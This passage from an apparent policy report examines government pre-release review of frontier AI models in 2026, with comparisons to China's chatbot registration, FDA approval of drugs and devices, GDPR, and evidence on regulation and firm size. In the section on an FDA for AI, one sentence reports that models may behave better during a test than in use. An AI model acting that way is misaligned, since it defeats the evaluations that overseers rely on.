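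Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to launch rather than early versions. This makes the test more realistic, but it leaves less time to run the review alongside the company's own work, as OpenAI did in June. A month of restricted staff access could set a developer back more than the later launch would, because it delays internal use.

The framework excludes open-weight models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. The June order contains no such exemption. Its benchmark measures hacking ability, which doesn't depend on how a developer distributes a model. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, according to the Daily Signal article *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

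The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. A company could avoid a review by choosing this less reversible kind of release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, argues that the framework depends on cooperation and was never going to be the right tool for models like Moonshot's Kimi K3. That explains why it leaves out Chinese companies, but not why it exempts American companies that publish their weights, since they could cooperate.

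### Developers and customers outside the group

The exemption from review gives open-weight developers up to a month's advantage over their closed rivals, but some of them still dislike it. Nolan found companies that feared customers would turn to closed models that look government-approved, and didn't know whether they could submit their own models for review. The loss of customers is so far only a prediction, though a plausible one for banks or hospitals that have to justify their choice of supplier.

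Smaller developers of closed models will mostly fall outside the framework because their systems are less advanced. They will have difficulty if they later approach the frontier without knowing where the threshold is. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that companies that officials hadn't briefed would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. A start-up with nothing else to sell would spend a month's budget during a full 30-day review, and it might struggle to spare experts to wait in Washington as OpenAI did.

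So far, though, the government has restricted only the leading companies, and neither case involved a small developer being kept out of the market. While Fable 5 was offline, its users could switch to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model, so the restriction probably helped Anthropic's competitors in the short term.

A more immediate problem is how the early customers are chosen. About 20 companies got GPT-5.6 first. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that roughly 100 organisations have approved access and that officials have published no criteria for joining them. Letting some organisations go first is reasonable, since a power company can use the time to find and fix its own weaknesses. The June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as places that need such tools, but without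 a public list of who has access, the public cannot check whether they are getting them.

Anthropic has never offered Mythos 5 to the public, so a security firm with access could keep its advantage over one without it for months. That matters more than a thirteen-day head start, which is small in most businesses. The government was only partly responsible for this division, since Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, two months before the order.

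Foreign customers had the least protection. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the administration's willingness to cut off all foreign use so abruptly undermined its programme for exporting American AI. A foreign bank choosing between an American model and a downloadable Chinese one now has a reason to pick the Chinese model, because no government can switch it off.

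### The argument over licensing

The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a nominally voluntary review is not voluntary when the government has punished a company that resisted. Critics on the right make similar arguments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an involuntary preapproval regime, and the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the June 12 directive as the preclearance that the order had disclaimed ten days earlier.

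Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, compares the government's review unfavourably with drug approval, which he also dislikes as a model for AI. He argues that a drug regulator follows an established procedure and must decide on technical grounds, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. De Mooy would add a right of appeal and a maximum review period, after which the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave reasons. She also has a good answer to the claim that security requires secrecy. The government has long published technical thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

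The legal basis for the directive is doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. Commerce sends such letters fairly often to stop particular sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, yet it applied worldwide. It also relied on a power over emerging technologies that Commerce had never used, according to an expert in the Miami Herald.

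The hardest legal question is whether a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this doubtful, because the user gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code. Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself count as controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

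Suspicions of favouritism come from an earlier dispute. In February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June directive. OpenAI's treatment two weeks later makes it less likely that officials were only retaliating against Anthropic. Still, Anthropic got an order backed by criminal penalties, while OpenAI got a request. That could reflect a grudge, or it could be because OpenAI had cooperated and had not yet launched. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

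Few of the people involved object to all government control. On the day of the directive, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Transformer says licensing may be necessary but calls this the worst version of it. The government acted three days after a launch, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials cannot keep up with AI. It moved that quickly by skipping the steps that slow rulemaking, including public comment and published reasons, and companies had no way to know in advance what would be allowed.

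By autumn the White House was emphasising commitments by the companies themselves. On September 29 six companies signed a one-page accord on safety controls and outside audits, which Trump described as self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed, after a meeting on December 3, to hire external auditors by the end of the year. These commitments cover how a company supervises itself and set no deadline for officials to approve a model.

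### Registration in China

China, unlike the United States, has a permanent procedure for review before release. Under its 2023 interim measures, a company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The company first runs its own tests. A technical document from February 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and said the service should answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. The company then applies to the regulator's provincial office, which examines the service and passes the application to the national office for a decision.

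The first companies passed the review quickly. Baidu had offered its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited group since March 2023 and opened it to everyone on August 31, 16 days after the measures took effect. Later applicants have commonly reported waits of several months, though the regulator publishes no average. A four-month wait would be about six times as long as Fable 5's absence and twice the typical gap between headline launches. Unlike Anthropic in June, though, a Chinese developer can plan for the delay.

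The regulator reported that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or about 20 a month. Another 105 applications built on registered models had gone through a lighter local procedure. So the process is manageable for many companies besides the largest. The count leaves out companies that failed or never applied, so it doesn't show how many the process discouraged. Foreign developers are in a much weaker position, because a company that builds a public service on someone else's model has to choose a registered one.

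DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, built some of the world's best open-weight models while these rules were in force. Their success counts against the claim that official approval always protects established companies. But the rules hardly apply to training, so neither company had to wait for a regulator before building its next model.

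## What approval rules did to drugs and medical devices

Since 1938, companies have needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. Congress gave the agency power over medical devices in 1976, after several well-publicised device failures. The FDA records when companies apply and when it decides, so researchers can measure the effects of approval much better in medicine than they yet can in AI.

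The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, generally only have to register their factories. For a Class II device, such as a hearing aid, the maker usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally require clinical evidence and full approval. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, whose FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device.

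The companies reported these costs themselves and may have exaggerated them. But $75 million would add about 40% to the cost of the $185 million training run described earlier, while a $5 million safety report would add less than 3%. An approval rule could therefore keep out companies that could afford a disclosure rule.

### The first device of its kind

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by the economist Ariel Dora Stern, compares the first high-risk device in each product category with the ones that followed. The first spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process. According to Fierce Biotech, Stern estimates that this delay adds $6.7 million to the $94 million average cost of bringing such a device to market.

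*Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014), an earlier version of the research that covers approvals from 1977 to 2007, found that officials' need for time to understand a new technology explained very little of the delay. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some redesigned models into new product categories, and the first model in each category still waited longer, although the agency already knew how defibrillators worked.

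Companies won approval faster once they knew what to submit. Stern studied nine kinds of device for which the FDA published its evaluation criteria after it had already approved several products. For drug-coated stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, the agency received its first application in 2002 and didn't publish criteria until 2008. Approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, for companies that applied after the criteria were published. Some of that improvement might have come anyway as reviewers gained experience. Still, publishing criteria is an easy way to shorten a review, and the White House gave it up when it kept its 2026 framework for AI models private.

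Small firms were less likely to pioneer new devices. Among makers of heart devices, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower for pioneers than for followers, depending on how Stern defined financial constraint. This may be because constrained firms can't afford the extra wait for approval, but firms with little money might avoid pioneering research even if approval were instant.

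Drugs follow a different pattern. Stern cites research by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, who found that the second drug for a disease took about a week longer to be approved than the first. Drugs resemble one another more than devices do, and the FDA has regulated them for longer, so a company with a new drug has a better idea of what reviewers want.

Frontier AI looks more like devices in this respect, because nobody has settled what a developer should have to prove. But its pioneers are some of the richest companies in the world. If the first model with a new ability waited longest for approval, the delay would slow the leaders and help the companies behind them. It would hurt a small developer that had found something new the most.

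Stern estimates that the extra 7.2 months used up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. For a model that its developer replaces after two months, the same share would be 10 to 13 days, about the length of GPT-5.6's wait in 2026.

### What patients got for the wait

A longer review delays patients' access to a product, but it also produces information about whether the product works. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared these two effects for heart stents sold in the EU and the US between 2004 and 2013. In the EU, private organisations certified that a stent was safe. In the US, the FDA required evidence that it was effective as well as safe, which often meant a large randomised trial.

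European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. The 81% of European products that never reached the US accounted for only 23% of the stents that European doctors used, so the difference in choice was smaller in practice.

American doctors had more evidence about the stents they implanted than European doctors did. Companies had published a clinical trial for 85% of the stents that the FDA approved, but for only 20% of those sold solely in the EU. The published trials averaged 1,313 patients for the FDA-approved stents and 280 for the EU-only stents.

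Grennan and Town tested whether doctors valued this information by looking at stent use in European hospitals while some stents were in trials for the American market. Use of those stents rose and became less erratic as the trials went on, which suggests that doctors were learning from the results. Use of stents without an American trial showed neither pattern. Doctors learned almost nothing from using them, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards.

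This is a problem for Gans's argument that people discover a technology's harms by using it, because they may not discover much unless someone collects the results. AI developers can see how customers use a closed model, which is more than a stent maker usually sees, but they often don't know what customers do with the answers.

Grennan and Town then estimated how much testing would have maximized the total benefit to patients and manufacturers. Trials should have been at least 16 to 17 months longer than the EU required, which would have raised the total benefit from stents there by as much as 3% to 7%. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the optimum. Europeans also benefited from American policy without paying for it, since their benefit from stents would have been 6.4% lower if the FDA had required no more testing than the EU did.

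The 16 months should not be applied to AI. Both governments required evidence of safety, so the comparison shows the value of extra evidence of effectiveness, not the value of a safety test. Stents also improved much more slowly than frontier AI models do. Their benefit to European patients grew by about 10% in nine years, or roughly 1% in ten months, so users would lose far more progress from an equal delay in AI.

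Slow review also shortens the time a patent protects sales of a drug or device, because the patent runs from its filing date. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model of this effect, which estimates that three more years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort for the EU market by about 13%. Lost patent time would matter less in AI, because few AI models stay on sale long enough for a patent to expire.

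### When the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers studied the effects of the FDA moving established types of device into a lower class. Twelve types, including soft contact lenses, went from Class III to Class II, and 56, including ventilator tubing, went from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared each with similar types whose class had not changed, and found no sign that the two groups' trends had been diverging before the change.

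| Change after the move | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | up by at least 140% | up 62%, not significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | up 600%, counted from applications to the FDA | up 72%, counted from patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | no clear change | down 32% |
| Reported hospitalisations | possible rise, not significant | down 61–71% |

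The 600% increase started from a low base. Before the change, a device type attracted 0.1 new firms a year, so the increase amounts to one extra firm about every 20 months. *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, by Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, discusses an earlier version of the study and gives figures of a similar scale, with 2.3 more new devices a year per type and roughly 30% of the flow from new entrants.

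After a device type moved from Class III to Class II, the companies with the least experience of FDA delays submitted about 850% more new devices, while the most experienced submitted about 50% more. The smallest companies also increased their patenting the most. This is strong evidence that full approval holds back small and inexperienced firms more than established ones, at least for familiar products.

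Devices moved to Class I became safer, even though Class I has looser rules. Rogers argues that this happened because their makers became easier to sue. In the 1990s, a company that met the FDA's Class II requirements could often use this as a defence in court, and it lost that defence when its device moved to Class I. Safety improved most at large companies, which had the most to lose from a lawsuit. When the FDA relaxed its rules for another group of devices in 2015, their makers had already lost the defence, and safety did not change.

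Lawsuits can replace review only if victims can sue and the company can pay. Both conditions may hold for most faulty AI products, but not for a model that could attack a power grid.

The safety results were also better for older types of device. Rogers estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II made devices less safe only if the type had been around for less than about 30 years. For moves to Class I, the threshold was 63 years. These thresholds are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered results. The FDA also chose to move types that it considered lower-risk. So the study gives little support for exempting the newest AI models from review, but it does support relaxing the rules for well-understood models.

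Regulators can be slow to move devices into a less strict class. The FDA took almost a decade to move soft contact lenses out of Class III, largely because it relied on manufacturers' confidential data. Over 80% of the device types still in Class III have passed Rogers's 30-year mark. In medicine, regulatory lag has also meant that strict rules stayed after the danger had become familiar, and newcomers bore most of the burden. Critics of AI law usually worry about the opposite kind of lag, where a new danger appears before the rule does.

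### Fees and deadlines

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

In 1997, Congress cut the FDA's deadline for standard drug reviews to ten months and left the deadline for priority drugs at six, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA promises to meet these deadlines for 90% of new drugs. Getting a drug to market can take longer, because the FDA may decide to ask for more evidence.

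Carpenter, the physician Jerry Avorn and the medical student Evan James Zucker tested whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. They compared the timing of approvals before and after the law, using approval times for all new drugs the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that got more time. The FDA disagreed, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal.

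Officials may have hurried to meet the deadline and missed something. Or difficult drugs may have taken all the available time, and would have caused more problems whenever the FDA approved them. The decades without deadlines help separate these explanations, because difficult drugs existed then too. But serious safety problems are rare among approved drugs, so a few cases can change the result. The study is a reason for caution about deadlines, but the evidence that review times fell is much stronger.

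An AI regulator with more staff and a deadline could probably decide faster too. De Mooy's proposal would put more pressure on the regulator than the FDA faces, because a company could normally release its model once the deadline passed, while a drug still needs approval after the FDA misses its deadline.

Critics of the drug law also complained that fees made the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulated. That risk would be larger in frontier AI, where perhaps five companies would pay most of the fees.

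### Updates without a new approval

Unlike approved drugs, software keeps changing, so the FDA lets manufacturers of devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan describing how they will update the product. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The manufacturer must set pass marks for the tests beforehand, according to the FDA's slides on the policy. StarFish Medical, a device design company, explains that the manufacturer will normally have to make a new submission if it can't follow the agreed method or wants to make a change that isn't in the plan.

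One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Suppose nurses complain about false alarms. The approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce them, as long as the new version still catches at least 950 of 1,000 recorded emergencies.

The manufacturer retrains it on records from more hospitals. The new version catches 960 emergencies and gives 30% fewer false alarms, so it is within the plan's limits. The manufacturer records the results, updates the label and releases the new version. If it had caught only 940 emergencies, the plan would not have allowed the release.

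Now suppose the retrained software can also warn nurses 15 minutes before a patient becomes unstable. That might save lives, but the plan only covers reducing false alarms. The manufacturer has to go back to the FDA before selling the software for this new purpose, even if its tests went perfectly.

Such a plan would partly solve the problem of gradual updates that Kwon and Casper describe. A developer could update its model freely as long as the model scored below agreed limits on tests of, say, hacking ability. Officials would measure the model against those fixed limits, so many small changes could not add up unnoticed.

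It would be much harder to list the permitted changes for a general-purpose model. The hospital software has one job, so its maker can say what an improvement would look like. Training a general-purpose model to write better software may also make it better at breaking into other people's software. A plan for such a model would have to limit dangerous abilities and allow most other changes, and it would miss any danger that nobody had thought to test for.

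The FDA published a draft of the guidance in April 2023 and the final version 20 months later. That is as long as an average EU law takes, although the guidance isn't binding.

### Whether AI could have an FDA

At a congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an agency like the FDA to weigh the risks and benefits of AI before large-scale release. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined what such an agency would need. They define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to stop a product based on the results. They argue that this approach works in medicine because of conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks.

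Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so officials can combine their experiences to learn about a drug's risks. But customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to other software, and a test of the original may then reveal little about the modified version. This is a serious objection to drug-style approval for open-weight models. It is weaker for closed models because the developer controls every version and could keep an exact copy of the one officials tested.

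A drug also has a defined use, such as lowering blood pressure, while people use the same AI model to write poems and attack computer networks. Regulators can authorise AI products that have a defined use. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for seriously considering approval of frontier models, notes that the FDA had authorised more than 800 devices with AI by May 2024. Each has a stated medical purpose. A regulator of general-purpose models would have to examine a few dangers rather than every use, as American officials did with hacking in 2026.

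Of the conditions that make drug approval work, a measurable endpoint is the hardest to reproduce for AI. A drug trial can count how many patients develop liver damage, which doctors know how to recognize, but nobody has a sample of AI catastrophes to study. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests of AI models to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models may also behave better during a test than in use.

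The FDA often approves drugs on a substitute measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because waiting to see who survives takes too long. A hacking test could play the same role for AI. But while researchers can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, they can't check whether a hacking score predicts catastrophes until some have happened.

Officials would also have trouble seeing what developers do. An AI company can run its tests privately, whereas drug trials involve hospitals and outside scientists, and a company has to register its drug with the FDA before testing it on people. Training a frontier model is easier to detect because it needs a lot of computing power, and cloud companies could report it. Supervising what happens after training takes staff. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, compared with 36 people in the EU unit that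 evaluates AI models.

Medical products usually pose little danger before they go on sale, because a failed drug goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model or misuse it inside the company. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some training runs should need approval too.

Drug companies have a reason to be honest with the officials who approve their products, because they expect to bring more products to the same officials. That reason is even stronger for an AI developer that launches a model every two months.

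Approving products quickly and studying them afterwards has worked less well. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had completed 26. A rule that let companies release AI models early in exchange for later testing would need penalties for companies that didn't do the testing.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval rules for AI. The FDA began with less power than it has now. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators might likewise learn from reporting rules before requiring approval. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst harm could come while officials were still learning.

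They also suspect, without offering proof, that approval works best in an industry with few companies, because officials can keep track of them all. If they are right, an agency that approved AI models could more easily keep track of five frontier developers than fifty. It might therefore tolerate a rule that kept newcomers out, even if no company had lobbied for it.

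## Studies of regulation and firm size in other industries

Medical devices are unusual because one agency decides whether they can be sold. Most industries face many smaller rules, and economists have studied whether these are harder on small firms. The answer depends partly on whether a rule is universal, binding every firm in a market, or size-limited, exempting firms below a threshold. California and New York put most of their frontier AI duties on large developers, so their laws are mainly size-limited. The largest estimates of harm to small firms come from universal rules.

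### Compliance work by size of firm

Few firms record what they spend on complying with regulation, so Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated it from the work their employees do. They identified which of the 19,636 tasks in a catalogue of American occupations involve compliance, then combined the result with pay data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance under their narrowest definition and 3.33% under their broadest, which includes tax paperwork.

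The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. At firms of around that size, the share is 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues have no group of unregulated firms for comparison, but the pattern remains when they compare firms within the same industry and state, or follow individual firms as their size changes.

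Fixed costs probably explain why the share falls among larger firms, which can afford specialists. The proportion of compliance spending that goes to specialists is almost three times as large at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50.

The rise among smaller firms may occur because the rules exempt them or because inspectors leave them alone. To find out which, Trebbi and colleagues tested whether firms spent more on each compliance task when agencies added requirements or when agencies hired more enforcement staff. Tasks on which spending rose with added requirements accounted for 97% of the gap between the smallest and the mid-sized firms. So exemptions seem to spare small firms much of the work, and the heaviest burden falls on firms that have outgrown the exemptions but are still too small to spread the cost. Similarly, in the earlier example of a $5 million duty that starts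 at $500 million in revenue, the burden is heaviest for firms just above the threshold.

The main weakness of this study is that it uses payroll data from existing firms, so it misses start-ups that never opened because of regulation. The estimate also leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and the fees of outside lawyers and accountants. In industry surveys, outside advisers made up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, so Trebbi and colleagues think leaving out their fees matters little. But a firm with ten employees rarely has a lawyer on staff, so outside fees could be a much larger share of its compliance costs than these averages suggest. The estimate may therefore understate the burden on the smallest firms.

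### Whether more rules mean fewer new firms

Bailey and Thomas (2015), in *Regulating Away Competition*, tested whether regulation reduces the number of start-ups. They measured regulation with RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage affects. They covered 215 industries from 1998 to 2011 and compared each industry with itself in other years, after removing changes common to all industries.

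A 10% increase in an industry's rules was associated with 0.5% fewer new firms. The average industry gained about 2,500 new firms a year, so 0.5% is roughly a dozen. Existing firms were no more likely to close.

Bailey and Thomas also concluded that large firms cope better with regulation, because they found a statistically significant fall in new firms among small firms but not among large ones. Their figures support this poorly. The estimated fall was bigger for large firms (0.6%) than for small ones (0.4%), but the large-firm estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

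*Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2017) used very similar data and found no measurable link between federal regulation and the falling rate at which Americans start businesses. It still found none after allowing for delayed effects, different types of regulation, and rules that reach an industry through its suppliers.

In *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020) traced the disagreement between Bailey and Thomas and Goldschlag and Tabarrok to their different measures. Bailey and Thomas counted new firms, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok used new workplaces as a percentage of existing ones. If a rule deterred one in ten founders in every industry, the start-up rate would fall from 4% to 3.6% in an industry where start-ups are rare and from 10% to 9% in one where they are common. A method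 that looks for the same percentage-point fall in every industry could easily miss this effect. When Chambers and colleagues let the effect differ between industries and over time, they found a link between more regulation and fewer start-ups.

They also consider Bailey and Thomas's result robust, which somewhat overstates the evidence. They repeated the test on five sets of data, and the effect on new workplaces was negative in four but statistically significant in only two.

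A more basic problem with counting words is that an exemption can register as more regulation, because it also takes words to write. Trebbi and colleagues checked RegData against changes known to have tightened or loosened regulation. After a 2005 law exempted oil and gas facilities from some environmental rules, the industry's spending on compliance work fell, but RegData showed regulation going up. A rule limited by firm size could therefore look stricter in this database than a rule covering all firms, although it binds fewer of them.

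It would also be risky to apply the 0.5% figure to AI, which starts with very few rules of its own. Taken literally, the estimate implies that a hundredfold increase in rules would reduce the number of new firms by about a fifth, but nobody has tested it on an increase anywhere near that large. It comes mostly from gradual changes in industries that regulators already knew well.

### Europe's data protection law

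The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became enforceable on May 25, 2018, two years after its adoption. Because such a large law took effect on a single day, researchers can compare before and after more clearly. The GDPR limits what companies can do with personal data, often requires them to get consent, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. It is close to a universal rule, because it applies to a two-person app developer as well as Google.

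The GDPR also applies to companies outside Europe if they handle the data of people in the EU, so researchers struggle to find unaffected firms for comparison. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, a review by the economist Garrett Johnson, lists this among the main difficulties in studying the law. Johnson concludes that most studies found harm to firms. He also reports some improvements in privacy, which the studies of investment and competition don't put a value on.

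In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the EU with investment in the US between January 2014 and April 2019. The first four rows of the table come from *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS. The last two come from a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), in which Jia, Jin and colleagues separated American investors from European ones.

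| Deals in EU ventures | Change in monthly number, relative to the US |
|---|---|
| All ventures | −26.1% |
| Ventures that depend more on data | −31% |
| Early-stage deals | −34% |
| Ventures up to three years old | −30.3% |
| Deals led by US investors | −20.6% |
| Deals by EU investors | −13.0%, not statistically significant |

The youngest companies did somewhat worse than average, which fits the fixed-cost argument. Companies selling to consumers began losing deals after the EU adopted the law in 2016, while those selling to businesses didn't begin losing them until May 2018.

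The strongest objection is that GDPR may also have affected the American comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman themselves warned, in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, that some of the money may have gone to American ventures. Suppose each side has 100 deals a month and investors move ten from Europe to America. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but comparing its 90 with America's 110 gives a fall of 18%. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, but that helps only if the money didn't go there either. The data also end less than a year after enforcement began, and the fall was largest in the first six months.

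The follow-up suggests that distance was part of the problem. American investors led fewer European deals but became more willing to join deals that Europeans led, and the chance that a deal included both American and European investors rose by about 37%. Jia and colleagues think the GDPR made European ventures harder to assess from abroad. Many large platforms announced how they would comply only around the day the law took effect, so small companies that relied on them could not know their own costs until then. Makers of new medical devices had a similar problem before the FDA published its criteria.

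In a revised version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues make a better comparison, between industries that rely heavily on personal data and industries that don't, in both Europe and the US. A general move of capital across the Atlantic would affect both kinds of industry, so it should no longer distort the result much. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones still fell by 19.2% in the data-reliant industries, relative to the others. This is good evidence that a universal law with unclear requirements can drive away outside investors, but it doesn't show that total investment fell by as much.

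### Websites that kept the big vendors

The GDPR also affected companies through their customers. Websites use outside vendors for tasks such as placing advertisements and counting visitors, and a website can be held responsible for what a vendor does with its visitors' data. *Privacy & Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the law took effect. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than smaller ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained relative market share.

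Johnson and colleagues found that by the end of 2018, both vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, except among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. On its own, then, the 17% figure doesn't show a lasting gain for Google. But the exception makes the result hard to dismiss, because it suggests that concentration stayed higher where websites had the most reason to fear a fine.

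In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found rising concentration. They found that even websites for audiences outside the EU, which the GDPR did not cover, reduced their connections to vendors. Those websites may have copied European practice or expected similar laws at home. If they were reacting to something else, a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the GDPR's effect.

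A small vendor could lose business here without spending anything on compliance, because website owners chose which vendors to use. Exempting the vendor might not have helped, since the owners would still have been responsible for their visitors' data and would still have felt safer with a company they had heard of. Nolan found that developers of open-weight models had the same worry about the American review framework.

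### The missing apps

The most dramatic estimate, which is also the least reliable, comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019, they found that over a third of the available apps left when the GDPR took effect, and that 47.2% fewer new apps arrived afterwards. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much, so the loss included apps that people wanted. With a model of the app market, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

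The researchers had no comparison group and admit that unaffected apps are hard to find. In *Response* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, computer scientists at Oxford, argue that the researchers mistook a clean-up by Google for an effect of the law. They point out that Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and that it removed those whose developers hadn't updated them.

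The dates support them. By their figures, the store lost about 620,000 apps between late March and the end of April 2018, and roughly another 750,000 between May 19 and October. The first drop, about 45% of the total, came before the GDPR applied. Developers could have left in anticipation, but Janßen and colleagues' own theory predicts that they wouldn't. In that theory, an existing app keeps earning money until it has to comply, so its owner has no reason to withdraw it sooner.

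Apple's store is a useful check because its apps had to follow the GDPR but Google could not remove them. The number of apps there did not change between the first and second quarters of 2018, then continued a slow decline that had started earlier.

A survey that Janßen and colleagues ran in October 2019 gives a more believable idea of the damage. Of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These shares are large for a single law, and the true ones may be higher because the survey missed developers who had left the business. Kollnig and Binns accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable.

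The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to causes other than the law, though Google was also reviewing submissions more strictly and had changed its search results to favour better apps. Without Google's records of which apps it removed and rejected, nobody can say how much of either fall the law caused.

### Firms that stop at 49 employees

French labour law provides the best-known evidence on rules that apply only above a certain firm size. Many duties start when a firm reaches 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council, and some firms avoid them by staying just below that size. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used this behaviour to estimate what the duties cost, with data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

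The study compares France with a hypothetical France that has no rules starting at 50 employees. It uses a standard economic model in which better managers run larger firms, so the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. The real data show too many firms just under 50 employees and too few just over. The extra firms just under 50 have given up some growth to avoid the rules, so their number can be used to estimate how expensive firms think the rules are. The estimate is equivalent to a tax on labour of about 2.3%.

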